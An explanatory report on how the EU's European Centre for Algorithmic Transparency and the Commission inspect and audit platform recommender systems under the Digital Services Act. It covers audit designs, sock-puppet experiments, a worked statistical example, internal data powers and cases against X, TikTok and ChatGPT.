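# How the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency inspects and audits platform algorithms

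## What ECAT does and the law it works under

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a group of scientists and technical experts inside the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. They study the algorithms that large online platforms use to rank, recommend and moderate content, and they support the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 EU law on the duties of online services. The Commission opened the centre in Seville on 18 April 2023, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), a notice from the Bavarian research alliance BayFOR. ECAT belongs to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, and works closely with the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the department that handles DSA cases.

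The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *About ECAT* (2026) divides the centre's work into three activities. The first, platform assessments and investigations, includes inspecting algorithmic systems to support enforcement, running technical tests of how those systems function, and advising on how regulators and researchers can obtain platform data. The second is research on the effects of algorithms on society, ways to measure risk, and methods for examining search and recommender systems (the algorithms that select and order what a user sees). The third is networking, in which ECAT exchanges knowledge with universities, civil society, national administrations and industry.

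ECAT supplies technical evidence, and the Commission makes the enforcement decisions. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024), the second of whom heads the unit, describe it as contributing expertise to the Commission's "exclusive supervisory and enforcement role". ECAT cannot open a case, find an infringement or impose a fine, though BayFOR mistakenly described the centre's primary task as enforcing the law. An ECAT engineer could measure how quickly a new account's feed fills with videos about extreme dieting, but the Commission makes the legal judgement about whether the platform should have foreseen that and done more about it.

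### Four duties, four technical questions

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers online intermediaries in general, but its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission oversees these largest services, and national authorities called Digital Services Coordinators enforce the law against the others (European Commission, 2026). The law has separate names for very large platforms and very large search engines, but this report calls both "very large platforms".

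On 6 November 2026 the European Commission's official list had 28 designated services, including TikTok, YouTube, Amazon, Temu and Wikipedia. Three are search engines: Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT. The stricter duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company. The Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026, so they have until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

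Article 34, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires a very large platform to identify, analyse and assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from its design, its algorithms or the way people use it. Systemic risks are risks to society at large. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists them as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors, or people's physical and mental well-being. For an engineer, the question is usually how often an ordinary user encounters something harmful and how much the algorithm adds to that.

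In May 2026, the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million because it judged that Temu had got this wrong. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*, a law firm's summary of the decision, reports that Temu had underestimated how often EU consumers were likely to come across illegal products and had misjudged how its own design helped to spread them. Part of the evidence came from mystery shopping, in which testers buy goods as ordinary customers would. A high percentage of the chargers they selected failed basic safety tests. This is good evidence that dangerous chargers were on sale, but weaker evidence of how many a typical shopper sees, because that depends on which products the ranking shows.

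Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found. TikTok, for example, labels videos made with AI. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that the company counted 75.7 million labelled videos in the year to 31 March 2026, about 70 percent of them labelled automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether this was all the synthetic video on the service. Without that total, the count shows how many videos were labelled but not how many were missed. To judge whether the labelling works, an examiner would have to sample videos, establish independently which ones were made with AI, and calculate what share of those were labelled.

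Article 27 requires a platform to tell users the main parameters of its recommender system, meaning the factors that do most to determine what it suggests. An examiner checks whether this description matches how the system behaves. Suppose a video app lists likes and follows as its main parameters. If two accounts with identical likes and follows receive very different feeds because one user spends longer on certain videos, the description has left out an important factor.

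The fourth duty, in Article 38, is to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer what someone is like or wants. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* gives a feed in chronological order as an example. One way to check this is to switch two accounts with very different histories to the unprofiled feed and see whether those histories still affect what each account is shown.

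The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which unites Europe's privacy regulators, would go further. In its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), it asks platforms to present the options equally, without nudging users towards the profiled one, and to stop collecting and processing data for profiling while the non-profiled feed is on. Anyone with an account can check how a menu presents the options, but checking whether profiling has stopped requires internal records, because a company can keep collecting data while the feed looks unprofiled.

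### Who examines a platform

Four kinds of examiner look at these systems, and the ones with the best view tend to be the least independent.

The platform can see everything, including its code, logs and experimental results, but it also has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. Scott and Jahangir found that X, in its risk assessment for 2026, acknowledged that AI features can lower the cost of producing "synthetic intimate imagery" but treated this mostly as a risk from material made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating X over sexual images made with its own chatbot, Grok.

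Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to pay for an independent compliance audit at least once a year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) sets the detailed rules and defines the auditing organisation as one that the audited provider "has contracted". The provider must not interfere with the audit or its conclusions, according to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Another recital, on Lexaris, calls for a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning that the auditor should have high but not absolute confidence that no misstatement has gone undetected.

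Companies pay their own auditors, which invites suspicion, but the auditors do not always find in their favor. After Pornhub again declined to introduce site-wide age verification, its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the company's reasons and rated it non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir, who report this, also caution that the risk reports and audits measure companies against the DSA's list of risks and do not establish whether users are safe.

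Academic researchers are independent of the platforms but have difficulty getting their data. Article 40 gives them two ways to do so. Under paragraph 12, they can ask a platform directly for data that is already publicly accessible on its service. Under paragraph 4, they can request non-public data, but only if a Digital Services Coordinator grants them "vetted researcher" status for one specific project. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, makes the final decision on most requests because most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out seven conditions, including affiliation to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a promise to publish the results free of charge.

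The detailed rules on access to non-public data came into force on 29 October 2025. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe the procedure. A researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in their own country or to the one in the platform's country, which makes the decision. That coordinator has 80 working days to send the platform a reasoned request or tell the researcher why it will not, though it can extend the deadline if it gives reasons. The platform may ask for changes to the request, for instance because the data does not exist. Commercial sensitivity does not automatically justify a refusal, but it can lead to tighter conditions, such as requiring the researcher to work on the data in a secure environment without taking it away.

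Results have been slow. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). As of mid-2026, the Irish coordinator had not yet used its power to request data for anyone, according to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a note by the law firm Matheson. One team describes its refusal in the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). It applied on the day the portal opened and heard in February 2026 that it had failed on five of seven points, including proof of its status as researchers and its security arrangements. Two of its members had earlier taken part in a pilot on this procedure, so inexperience does little to explain the refusal.

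As of 16 September 2026, the coordinators had approved no application for non-public data, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS. The catalogues in which platforms should describe the data they hold were still superficial, so applicants had to guess what to ask for.

The fourth examiner is the Commission, working with ECAT. It does not depend on the platform for money or permission, and it can demand internal data and an explanation of how an algorithm works. But it is not disinterested, because the same institution gathers the evidence, brings the case and sets the fine. Outsiders see only the evidence it chooses or is obliged to publish.

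### Audits, inspections and tests

Because so many parties examine platforms, terms get confused, especially "audit". An algorithm audit is a structured study of how a deployed algorithm behaves and what harm it may cause. Academics, journalists and regulators all carry them out, and the JRC has its own classification of them. The independent compliance audit under Article 37 is closer to what an accountancy firm does. It covers all of a company's obligations under the DSA, many of which, such as complaint procedures and transparency reports, have little to do with algorithms.

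ECAT lists "inspections" and "technical tests" separately without formally defining either, but their stated purposes distinguish them. An inspection examines a platform's algorithmic system to support enforcement, and it may draw on internal material as well as outside observation. A technical test is a narrower trial or measurement that shows how some part of the system functions, such as the two-account comparison for the unprofiled feed. One inspection may include many tests. Each test produces a measurement, and showing that the measurement amounts to a breach of the law requires further argument.

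### How a case proceeds

The Commission usually begins a case with a request for information, which the platform has to answer. Lacourt (2024) explains in *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* that the Commission may open formal proceedings if it suspects an infringement, based on its own monitoring or other reliable sources. Later it may issue preliminary findings, a provisional statement of what it believes the platform did wrong. The platform can reply before anything becomes final. The case may then end in a decision of non-compliance, with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or the Commission may accept commitments from the platform and make them binding, which Peers likens to a settlement.

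X has gone through the whole sequence. The first request for information to X in the European Commission's list is dated 12 October 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings on 18 December 2023 and issued preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. It fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025 and accepted X's plan to correct the problems in July 2026. The list doesn't include replies from X or any other platform, so the public sees much more of the Commission's side of the exchange than of the platforms'.

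Peers lists three grounds for the fine: deceptive use of the blue tick, poor access to data for researchers and an inadequate archive of advertisements. These have little to do with recommendation algorithms. X's recommender systems are under a separate investigation, which the Commission announced in January 2026.

Other cases have led to both commitments and preliminary findings. On the same day in June 2025, the Commission accepted binding commitments from the marketplace AliExpress on some issues and issued preliminary findings against it on the risk of illegal products. It fined AliExpress €550 million thirteen months later. TikTok has twice avoided a non-compliance decision by making commitments, in August 2024 and December 2025, but it has since received further preliminary findings, most recently on 6 November 2026.

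### What is public and what is not

The Commission issues a press release for most of these steps and also publishes the decision for some. It does not record what ECAT contributed anywhere in its list of enforcement actions.

ECAT's research is much easier to follow than its casework, which is confidential. The centre's news pages report on papers, workshops and conference talks, and its newsletter archive is public. Some of the research, such as a study of how young people use AI chatbots for emotional support, is not closely related to any DSA case. ECAT does not publish its inspection reports, the data it receives from platforms or the full results of tests it runs for an investigation.

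This limits what an outsider can attribute to the centre. A paper by ECAT researchers is good evidence that they know how to use a method, but it does not establish that they used it on a particular platform in a particular case. If Commission officials describe tests in an investigation without naming ECAT, the tests may not be the centre's work, because DG CONNECT can also draw on its own staff, outside contractors and published research.

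## Designing an audit and testing an algorithm from outside

ECAT keeps its inspection reports confidential, but researchers at the Joint Research Centre have published a guide to the methods available for such work. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier algorithm audits and explains how each kind could help people apply the DSA. The researchers state in a disclaimer that the views are their own and not an official position of the Commission.

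The authors started from well-known papers and keyword searches, which produced about 300 studies, including reports and news articles. They kept those that either explained how to investigate an algorithm's risks or gave a concrete example. They read the remaining 40 in full and added some of the papers those 40 cited. They call this a narrative review and acknowledge that it is less comprehensive than a systematic one. It also uses only public studies, so it leaves out the tests that platforms' own safety teams run.

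### Four kinds of audit

Earlier classifications grouped audits by how the researchers got their data, for example by copying web pages or running automated accounts. Panigutti and colleagues think this made sense when outsiders had few ways to get data. The DSA has since created several more, and compliance auditors can get access to a company's internal systems, so two examiners may now use very different data to answer the same question. Panigutti and colleagues therefore sort audits by purpose.

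| Design | Question | Typical evidence | DSA duties it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-uncovering | Does the algorithm cause a harm that nobody has noticed yet? | Anything from users' anecdotes to systematic investigations | Assessing and reducing systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) |
| Reverse engineering | Which inputs or internal steps determine what the algorithm does? | Measurements from controlled experiments | Explaining the main parameters, offering an unprofiled option and limiting profiling in advertising (Articles 27, 38, 26(3) and 28(2)) |
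| Interface design | How do buttons and layout influence users, and through them the algorithm? | Expert assessments and research with users, mostly qualitative | Assessing and reducing systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) |
| Risk-measuring | How much does the algorithm contribute to a known risk? | Statistical estimates from experiments or past data | Assessing and reducing systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) |

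Risk-uncovering studies often begin by accident. In one case from the review, users of Booking.com noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores. They tested this by submitting different scores, then used their reviews to alert others.

On interface design, the review cites work by Munn and colleagues on YouTube's comment section, where downvotes did not reduce a comment's upvote count and the comments with the most engagement rose to the top. They concluded that this design encouraged people to write provocative comments, which attracted more engagement and so became more visible.

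One kind of study can build on another. Journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* used automated accounts to investigate whether TikTok was leading teenagers towards harmful videos. A reverse-engineering study could then test whether likes or watch time caused such videos to appear in a feed, and a risk-measuring study could estimate how many more of them a user would see as a result.

### How a controlled test works

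Much testing from outside is black-box testing, in which the examiner changes the algorithm's inputs and records its outputs without seeing the steps in between. In a grey-box test, the examiner knows something about those steps, perhaps from company documents, and designs the experiment to isolate one of them.

Panigutti and colleagues give the example of a study of Facebook advertising by Andreou and colleagues. Andreou's team assumed that Facebook inferred facts about its users, selected an audience and then matched people with advertisements. The team ran its own advertising campaigns, so it knew which characteristics it had targeted and could compare them with the explanations Facebook gave under "Why am I seeing this?"

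A controlled test needs a hypothesis that the results could contradict. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) predicted that two identical users' feeds would diverge if one user interacted with the feed and the other only scrolled. They also predicted that the more active user would gradually see less popular posts, but rejected this because the data did not support it. They ran the experiments in the summer of 2021, so the study is now more useful as an example of method than as a description of TikTok.

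The treatment is whatever the examiner deliberately changes. In this study it was usually an action, such as following a creator, liking a post or watching a video for longer. The examiner also has to control for confounding variables, which are other differences between the accounts that could affect the result. If all the active accounts had been in Germany and all the passive ones in the United States, location could have explained any difference between their feeds. Boeker and Urman therefore ran both accounts in a pair on the same computer at the same time, through internet addresses in the same country. When they varied location in separate tests, it had a strong effect.

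The auditor next chooses an outcome to measure. Boeker and Urman mainly measured the overlap between two accounts' feeds. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of posts that both accounts saw divided by the number of distinct posts that at least one of them saw. If two accounts see 100 posts each and have 50 in common, the index is 50 divided by 150, or one third.

An audit's conclusion can depend on which outcome it measures. An account that watched only 25% of selected videos diverged from its twin faster than one that watched 75%, which suggests that watching less had the larger effect. But the posts in the 75% account's feed grew similar to one another more quickly, which suggests that watching more had the larger effect.

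The examiner also needs a baseline for random variation. In 11 of their 39 scenarios, Boeker and Urman had both accounts scroll without interacting, and between 66% and 70% of the posts still differed. Without this baseline, an examiner who found that 70% of posts differed between an active and a passive account might conclude that personalisation was strong, even though two idle accounts would differ about as much.

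They repeated each scenario about 20 times and collected 30,436 different posts in all. Following a creator had the strongest effect of the actions they tested. The abstract ranks likes second, ahead of watch time, but the results section puts watch time marginally ahead. It seems safest to treat the two as roughly equal.

Comparing feeds in this way doesn't require judging what the videos contain, but measuring a risk usually does. *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms* (Hussein, Juneja and Mitra, 2020) tested whether a user's age, gender, location or viewing history affected how much misinformation YouTube showed them. A shorter account of the audit, *Investigating the impact of personalization on misinformation present in algorithmically curated content* (Juneja and Mitra, 2020), reports that it used over 150 Google accounts and covered five topics: 9/11, chemtrails, the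 flat earth, the moon landing and vaccines. Some accounts were new. Others were first used to watch 20 popular videos that all promoted a conspiracy theory, all debunked it or all took no side.

The researchers used the accounts to collect 56,475 videos, of which 2,943 were unique. They labelled 462 of the unique videos as promoting misinformation, 501 as debunking it and 1,980 as neutral. To reduce random differences, they used the same browser version throughout, ran searches at the same time and waited 20 minutes after each search so that it would not influence the next. Their data did not follow a bell-shaped distribution, so they compared the groups with statistical tests that do not assume one.

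For new accounts, age, gender and location had no significant effect on the amount of misinformation in search results. Viewing history did affect recommendations. Accounts that had watched videos promoting 9/11 conspiracy theories were recommended more misinformation than accounts that had watched neutral or debunking ones. Accounts with an anti-vaccine history, by contrast, were recommended more debunking videos but received more misinformation in their search results. Juneja and Mitra name vaccines as the only exception to the general pattern, but their detailed results show a similar reversal for flat-earth videos in the top five recommendations.

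### Simulated users and other sources of data

Both studies used sock puppets, which are accounts or agents that imitate users, to record how a platform responds. Examiners can operate them by hand or automate them. People handle unexpected situations better than automation does, but paying them to scroll for weeks is expensive.

Automation allows much larger studies. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes bots that ran more than 12,000 sessions in YouTube's news section during the French presidential campaign of 2022. They watched about 59,000 videos and recorded 1.31 million recommendations. While autoplay was running, the bots did not click, like or search, which isolated the path YouTube follows by default. The results are less informative about people who choose their own videos.

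A carrier puppet also puts material on the platform that real people may see, as Andreou and colleagues did with their advertisements. It can test systems that a passive account would never reach, but it may affect people who have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

Other sources are better for learning what real users experience. In data donation, volunteers share their platform records or install a browser extension that collects what they see. The data is authentic, but the volunteers may not be typical users. Surveys and interviews can show how people feel about a feed, but respondents sometimes give answers they think will make them look good.

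Scraping is the use of software to copy information from web pages. It does not depend on the platform agreeing to supply data, but the software needs constant maintenance because page layouts change. An application programming interface (API) lets a researcher's software request data directly, which is more convenient, but the platform controls what data is available.

The DSA has added two public data sources. Online platforms must submit their reasons for content moderation decisions to the DSA Transparency Database, and very large platforms must publish repositories of the advertisements they have shown. These cover far more decisions than a few hundred test accounts could. But the database records only content the platform acted on, so auditors cannot use it to measure how much harmful content the platform missed.

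Automated accounts also have to get past a platform's defences. Boeker and Urman gave each account its own phone number and internet address and disguised the automation, but still had to complete the login check by hand. They discarded several runs because of technical faults, such as a bot getting stuck on one video. A platform that recognises a test account could block it, or treat it differently without the examiner noticing. Terms of service often restrict automated accounts too. TikTok's terms prohibited scraping for commercial purposes, and Boeker and Urman argued that this did not cover academic work.

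Making sock puppets behave realistically is harder. Many follow a fixed script, such as liking every video with a certain hashtag. *AutoLike* (2025) contrasts this with its own more adaptive approach. Some of Boeker and Urman's simulated users had interests so common, such as football, food and cats, that liking matching posts did little to distinguish their feeds.

Researchers have started using language models to decide what a simulated user does next. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) bases each persona on survey data and compares the same persona under different conditions. A general bias toward political videos in the model should cancel out in this comparison, but only if it is equally strong in both conditions. A model that responds too strongly to alarming videos would distort the results more in a feed that contained more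 of them.

Ma and Ren (2026) write in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* that it is often hard to tell why a simulated user made a particular choice, and that models can respond in biased ways depending on a user's language, education or culture. *PersonaAct* (2026) bases its simulated users on interviews to make them more lifelike. When their behaviour was changed, some short-video platforms adjusted their recommendations more readily than others.

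Recent research news from the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is mostly about other methods. *ECAT scientists win Best Paper Award at RecSys 2025 in Prague* (2025) reports on a technique for reducing unwanted recommendations, which De Toni and three JRC researchers tested on a large dataset from a video platform. *New research survey for young users of AI chatbots* (2026) announces a survey.

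None of the latest items on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's news page describes a study with simulated users, though these items do not cover its confidential casework. An earlier newsletter from the Centre relayed results from a study that used test accounts imitating boys and young men. The researchers classed 61.5% of the content recommended to the YouTube Shorts accounts as toxic, compared with 34.7% for the TikTok accounts.

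### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, an examiner checks whether a video app shows more body-image videos to people who linger on them. The examiner creates 20 matched pairs of accounts and randomly assigns one account in each pair to the treatment. The treatment account watches every body-image video to the end, while the other account watches every video for the same few seconds. Each account sees 200 videos. Two people then label the videos by theme without knowing which account saw them.

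On average, body-image videos fill 30% of the treated feeds (60 of 200 videos) and 6% of the control feeds (12 of 200). The average difference is 24 percentage points, but it varies from pair to pair.

Suppose these differences have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 10 points. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is 10 divided by the square root of 20, or about 2.24 points. With 20 pairs, a 95% interval extends about 2.09 standard errors on each side of the average, giving 24 ± 4.7 points, or roughly 19 to 29.

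The test contains only 20 independent comparisons, because the videos in a feed are not independent. If the app infers an interest in body image from the tenth video, that can affect the next 190. Treating each group's 4,000 videos as independent observations is an easy mistake, and it would narrow the interval to ± 1.6 points. With five pairs and the same spread, the interval would be ± 12.4 points, and showing each account more videos would not narrow it much.

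The YouTube audit may have this problem. Juneja and Mitra report statistical tests on as many as 14,740 recommendations, but they used hundreds of accounts at most. This suggests that they counted each recommended video as a separate observation, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The effect of viewing history on vaccine searches is especially doubtful because it barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

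In the invented test, the examiner can reasonably conclude that lingering caused the extra exposure, because one account in each pair was randomly assigned to linger. That conclusion covers only these accounts on this app at the time of the test. Real teenagers may linger less consistently than a script does.

The result also does not show harm. The body-image label might cover advice on accepting one's appearance as well as extreme dieting, and a sock puppet is not a real person whose self-esteem could suffer. To show harm, the examiner would need evidence about people, for instance from a study that tracked both what users saw and how their well-being changed.

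Boeker and Urman point out that people can watch disturbing things without liking them, and that users can undo a like but cannot "unwatch" a video. This partly answers a defence the company might offer, that it was giving users what they wanted.

### A hard case: ChatGPT

Most of these methods developed around feeds and search results, where an algorithm selects or orders things other people made, whereas ChatGPT writes its own answers. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because, among other things, it can search the web in response to a question. The DSA's definition of a search engine allows for results "in any format". João Pedro Quintais, a law professor cited by The Next Web, thinks ChatGPT has the functions of a search engine, a platform and something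 closer to a publisher of its own content.

OpenAI reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that this is only part of ChatGPT's audience, since many conversations involve no web search. They think the chat function may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not settled the question.

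Suppose an examiner wants to measure how often ChatGPT gives people wrong information about voting. This is a risk-measuring study, and Panigutti and colleagues expect their classification to work for generative AI. The hard part is deciding what to count. An answer might contain four correct statements and one wrong deadline, so the examiner has to choose whether to score whole answers or individual statements. Someone also has to check the statements against official sources.

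Citations are easier to count, so an examiner could compare the sources in two answers much as Boeker and Urman compared feeds. The comparison could help show whether ChatGPT favours certain news publishers, which Vermeulen and Lemoine believe OpenAI's risk assessment should cover. It would not detect an answer that cited a reliable page but misreported it.

The same question can also produce different answers each time, so the examiner has to ask it repeatedly under identical conditions to establish a baseline. Suppose the examiner is testing how the language of a question affects the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. If the examiner asks in French before a model update and in Polish after it, the update is a confounding variable. But if ChatGPT searches the web less often when people ask in Polish, that may be one of the ways language affects accuracy, so the examiner should record the difference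 and not try to remove it.

Matched pairs are hard to maintain in conversations with a language model. Two accounts can scroll past the same number of videos, but a person's next message depends on the last answer, so two conversations soon diverge. Fixed questions keep them comparable but make them less realistic. A second language model could simulate the user, but the results would then partly reflect that model's behaviour.

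The examiner also needs a new comparison to estimate what ChatGPT adds to the risk. On a video platform, the examiner can separate a false video from the decision to recommend it, but ChatGPT can both produce a false statement and show it to the user. The examiner could compare ChatGPT's answers with what people would find through a conventional search engine, although people might ask the two services different questions.

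ECAT's third research workshop, scheduled for 25 November 2026, focuses on generative AI (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *ECAT Research Workshop 2026*, 2026). An outside audit of ChatGPT, however well designed, cannot show everything an examiner would want to know. For example, the citations show which sources ChatGPT used in an answer, but not which others it retrieved and left out.

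## Examining internal data, documents and code

An examiner would need OpenAI's records to find out which pages ChatGPT retrieved and left out. The DSA gives the Commission four main ways to get such material from a very large platform without first opening formal proceedings.

### Powers to see inside a platform

Article 40(1) obliges a platform to give the Commission the data it needs to monitor and assess compliance. The Commission must give reasons for its request and allow a reasonable time. The data can cover how accurate a recommender system is, how the company tested it and, where appropriate, what it was trained on. Under Article 40(3), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, the platform must also explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithms on request. Raw data may be useless without that explanation, since a column headed "q_score"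 could hold a prediction of watch time or a penalty for poor picture quality.

Under Article 67, the Commission can request information from a platform and from other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, including the firms that audited the platform. A platform can ignore a simple request without being fined, but not a request made by formal decision. The Commission can fine it up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for a false or misleading answer to either. In October 2024 the Commission asked YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok about the parameters of their algorithms, as the MEP Liesbet Sommen (2025) noted in *Timeframe for the investigations into online platforms under the Digital Services Act*.

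Article 69 allows inspections on the company's premises, much like dawn raids in competition cases. Officials can enter buildings, copy records, seal rooms and require access to IT systems and algorithms. Experts appointed by the Commission can accompany them. According to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, they may demand explanations of the algorithms and question key personnel.

Under its monitoring powers in Article 72, the Commission can order a platform to give access to its databases and algorithms, explain them and keep relevant documents. It can appoint outside experts and auditors to help.

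None of these articles gives ECAT powers of its own. According to its launch announcement, reprinted by the transatlantic business group EACCNY, ECAT would help analyse the companies' risk assessments and inspect their systems when the Commission required it. ECAT's staff work for the Commission, so the Commission can presumably involve them without appointing them as outside experts. They could help draft requests and read the replies. A request for the scores and positions of every candidate video in 100,000 sampled feeds, for example, would produce data an engineer could analyse, whereas one for "all data on the recommender" might produce an unmanageable number of files.

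ECAT has not published a review of any platform's source code. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it has carried one out.

### What each kind of material can show

Risk assessments and design documents show what a company knew and considered. If a design document lists "less time in app" as a drawback of switching off autoplay, the company understood the trade-off. The document does not prove that the finished product works as described.

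Logs record what the platform showed to real users and what those users did next. Inspectors can use them to answer questions that they could not answer with test accounts, such as how many 14-year-olds were still watching after midnight. But logs contain only what the company chose to record, so a log of the videos people watched will not show which ones the algorithm rejected unless the company stored those too.

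Platforms also run their own experiments, usually called A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users a different version of the product. These can provide better evidence of cause and effect than sock puppets because the subjects are real people, possibly millions of them. However, the company chooses what to measure, and may know exactly how autoplay affects advertising revenue without ever having studied how it affects sleep. It could also hand over only the flattering results, so an examiner should ask for the full register of experiments before choosing which ones to read.

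Source code shows which data a system can read and which fixed rules it applies. The code might contain a rule that keeps videos labelled as self-harm out of teenagers' feeds, but it would not show how often those labels are right.

Code alone rarely determines how a modern recommender behaves, because the system learns most of its behaviour from data. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until its predictions fit users' past behaviour. Two companies running identical code could recommend very different videos because they trained their models on different users' data. A company can also change its feed overnight by retraining the model, without editing the code.

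An examiner needs the trained model, the settings that staff adjust by hand and a sample of real inputs. With copies of these, the examiner can rerun the system and change one thing at a time. These reruns don't show how people would react. If the ranking changes, users watch different videos, which changes the data used in the next round of training.

### Which factors really drive the ranking?

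When a platform describes its main parameters under Article 27, it must also give the reasons for their relative importance. Suppose an app tells users that likes matter most. Its code scores each video as 5 times the predicted chance of a like, plus 0.1 times the predicted number of seconds watched. A like has 50 times the weight of a second of watching, so the disclosure looks accurate.

Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 4% chance of liking video A and will watch it for 20 seconds. The score is 0.2 + 2, or 2.2. For video B, it predicts a 1% chance of a like and 30 seconds of watching, so the score is 0.05 + 3, or 3.05. Video B ranks higher even though the user is four times as likely to like video A, and the order would be the same if likes were removed from the formula.

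An examiner could repeat this exercise on thousands of real feeds, removing one factor at a time and counting how many of the top ten videos change. But if the system uses both seconds watched and the share of the video watched, removing just one may change little because they carry much the same information. A user's past likes can also still influence the feed after the predicted like is removed from the formula, because they may help the model predict watch time.

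Sometimes an outside test can expose a false explanation. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) cites an earlier study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. The test proved the explanation wrong but could not establish why TikTok showed those videos.

### Does a "non-profiled" feed use a profile?

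An examiner with inside access can test whether the unprofiled feed required by Article 38 uses a person's history. The examiner reruns a single feed request with another user's history, keeping the time, location, language and random numbers fixed. If the list changes, the feed uses that history, and if thousands of swaps change nothing, that is strong evidence that this version of the feed does not. This test is less noisy than comparing two accounts from outside.

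The swap has to include everything the platform has derived from the history. Recommenders often compress a person's past behaviour into a list of numbers called an embedding, which the company may store separately from the viewing log. An examiner who swapped the log but not the embedding could wrongly conclude that the feed wasn't using a profile. The source code is very useful here because it shows where the feed gets its data.

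The law leaves some cases unclear. An engineer can establish that a list of videos popular in the user's city uses a fact about the user, but whether this amounts to profiling is a question for lawyers.

### The demand for X's documents

On 17 January 2025 the Commission took three steps to investigate X's recommender system, as part of proceedings it had opened in December 2023. EU Reporter's *Commission addresses additional investigatory measures to X* reproduces the announcement, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA* describes the measures. X had until 15 February to supply internal documentation on the system and recent changes to it. It had to preserve documents on future changes to its algorithms until the end of 2025. It also had to give the Commission access to some of its commercial APIs, so that officials could examine content moderation and how accounts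 go viral.

The documentation describes how the system is supposed to work, and investigators can check that description against data from the APIs. The preservation order makes it harder for a company to change its algorithm and lose the evidence of how the earlier version worked.

There is no public account of what X handed over or what the Commission learned from it. The December 2025 fine concerned other matters. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender system to cover all systemic risks, including those from X's announced switch to a Grok-based system, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*. If X makes that switch, the documents from early 2025 may be of little use for understanding the new system.

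In its separate investigation of Grok, the Commission is examining, among other things, whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). This can be established without reading code. The law professor Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, was still treating the investigation as unfinished on 3 December 2026.

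### TikTok's addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and breached the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the evidence: TikTok's risk assessment reports, its internal data and documents, its replies to several requests for information, a review of the scientific literature and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. The Commission did not mention source code or ECAT, or specify what the internal data contained, so it is unclear whether it saw the results of TikTok's own experiments.

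This evidence suits some findings better than others. The Commission thought TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Officials could check that largely by reading the assessment.

Showing that the design causes compulsive use is harder. The Commission cited research suggesting that constant new content puts the brain into "autopilot mode" and may reduce self-control. This general research makes the harm plausible, but a randomised test that removed infinite scroll for some TikTok users would provide more direct evidence. The Commission also thought the screen-time tools were ineffective because users could easily dismiss them. Anyone with the app can check how easy they are to dismiss, but measuring how much they reduce use would require TikTok's logs, and the Commission published no figures.

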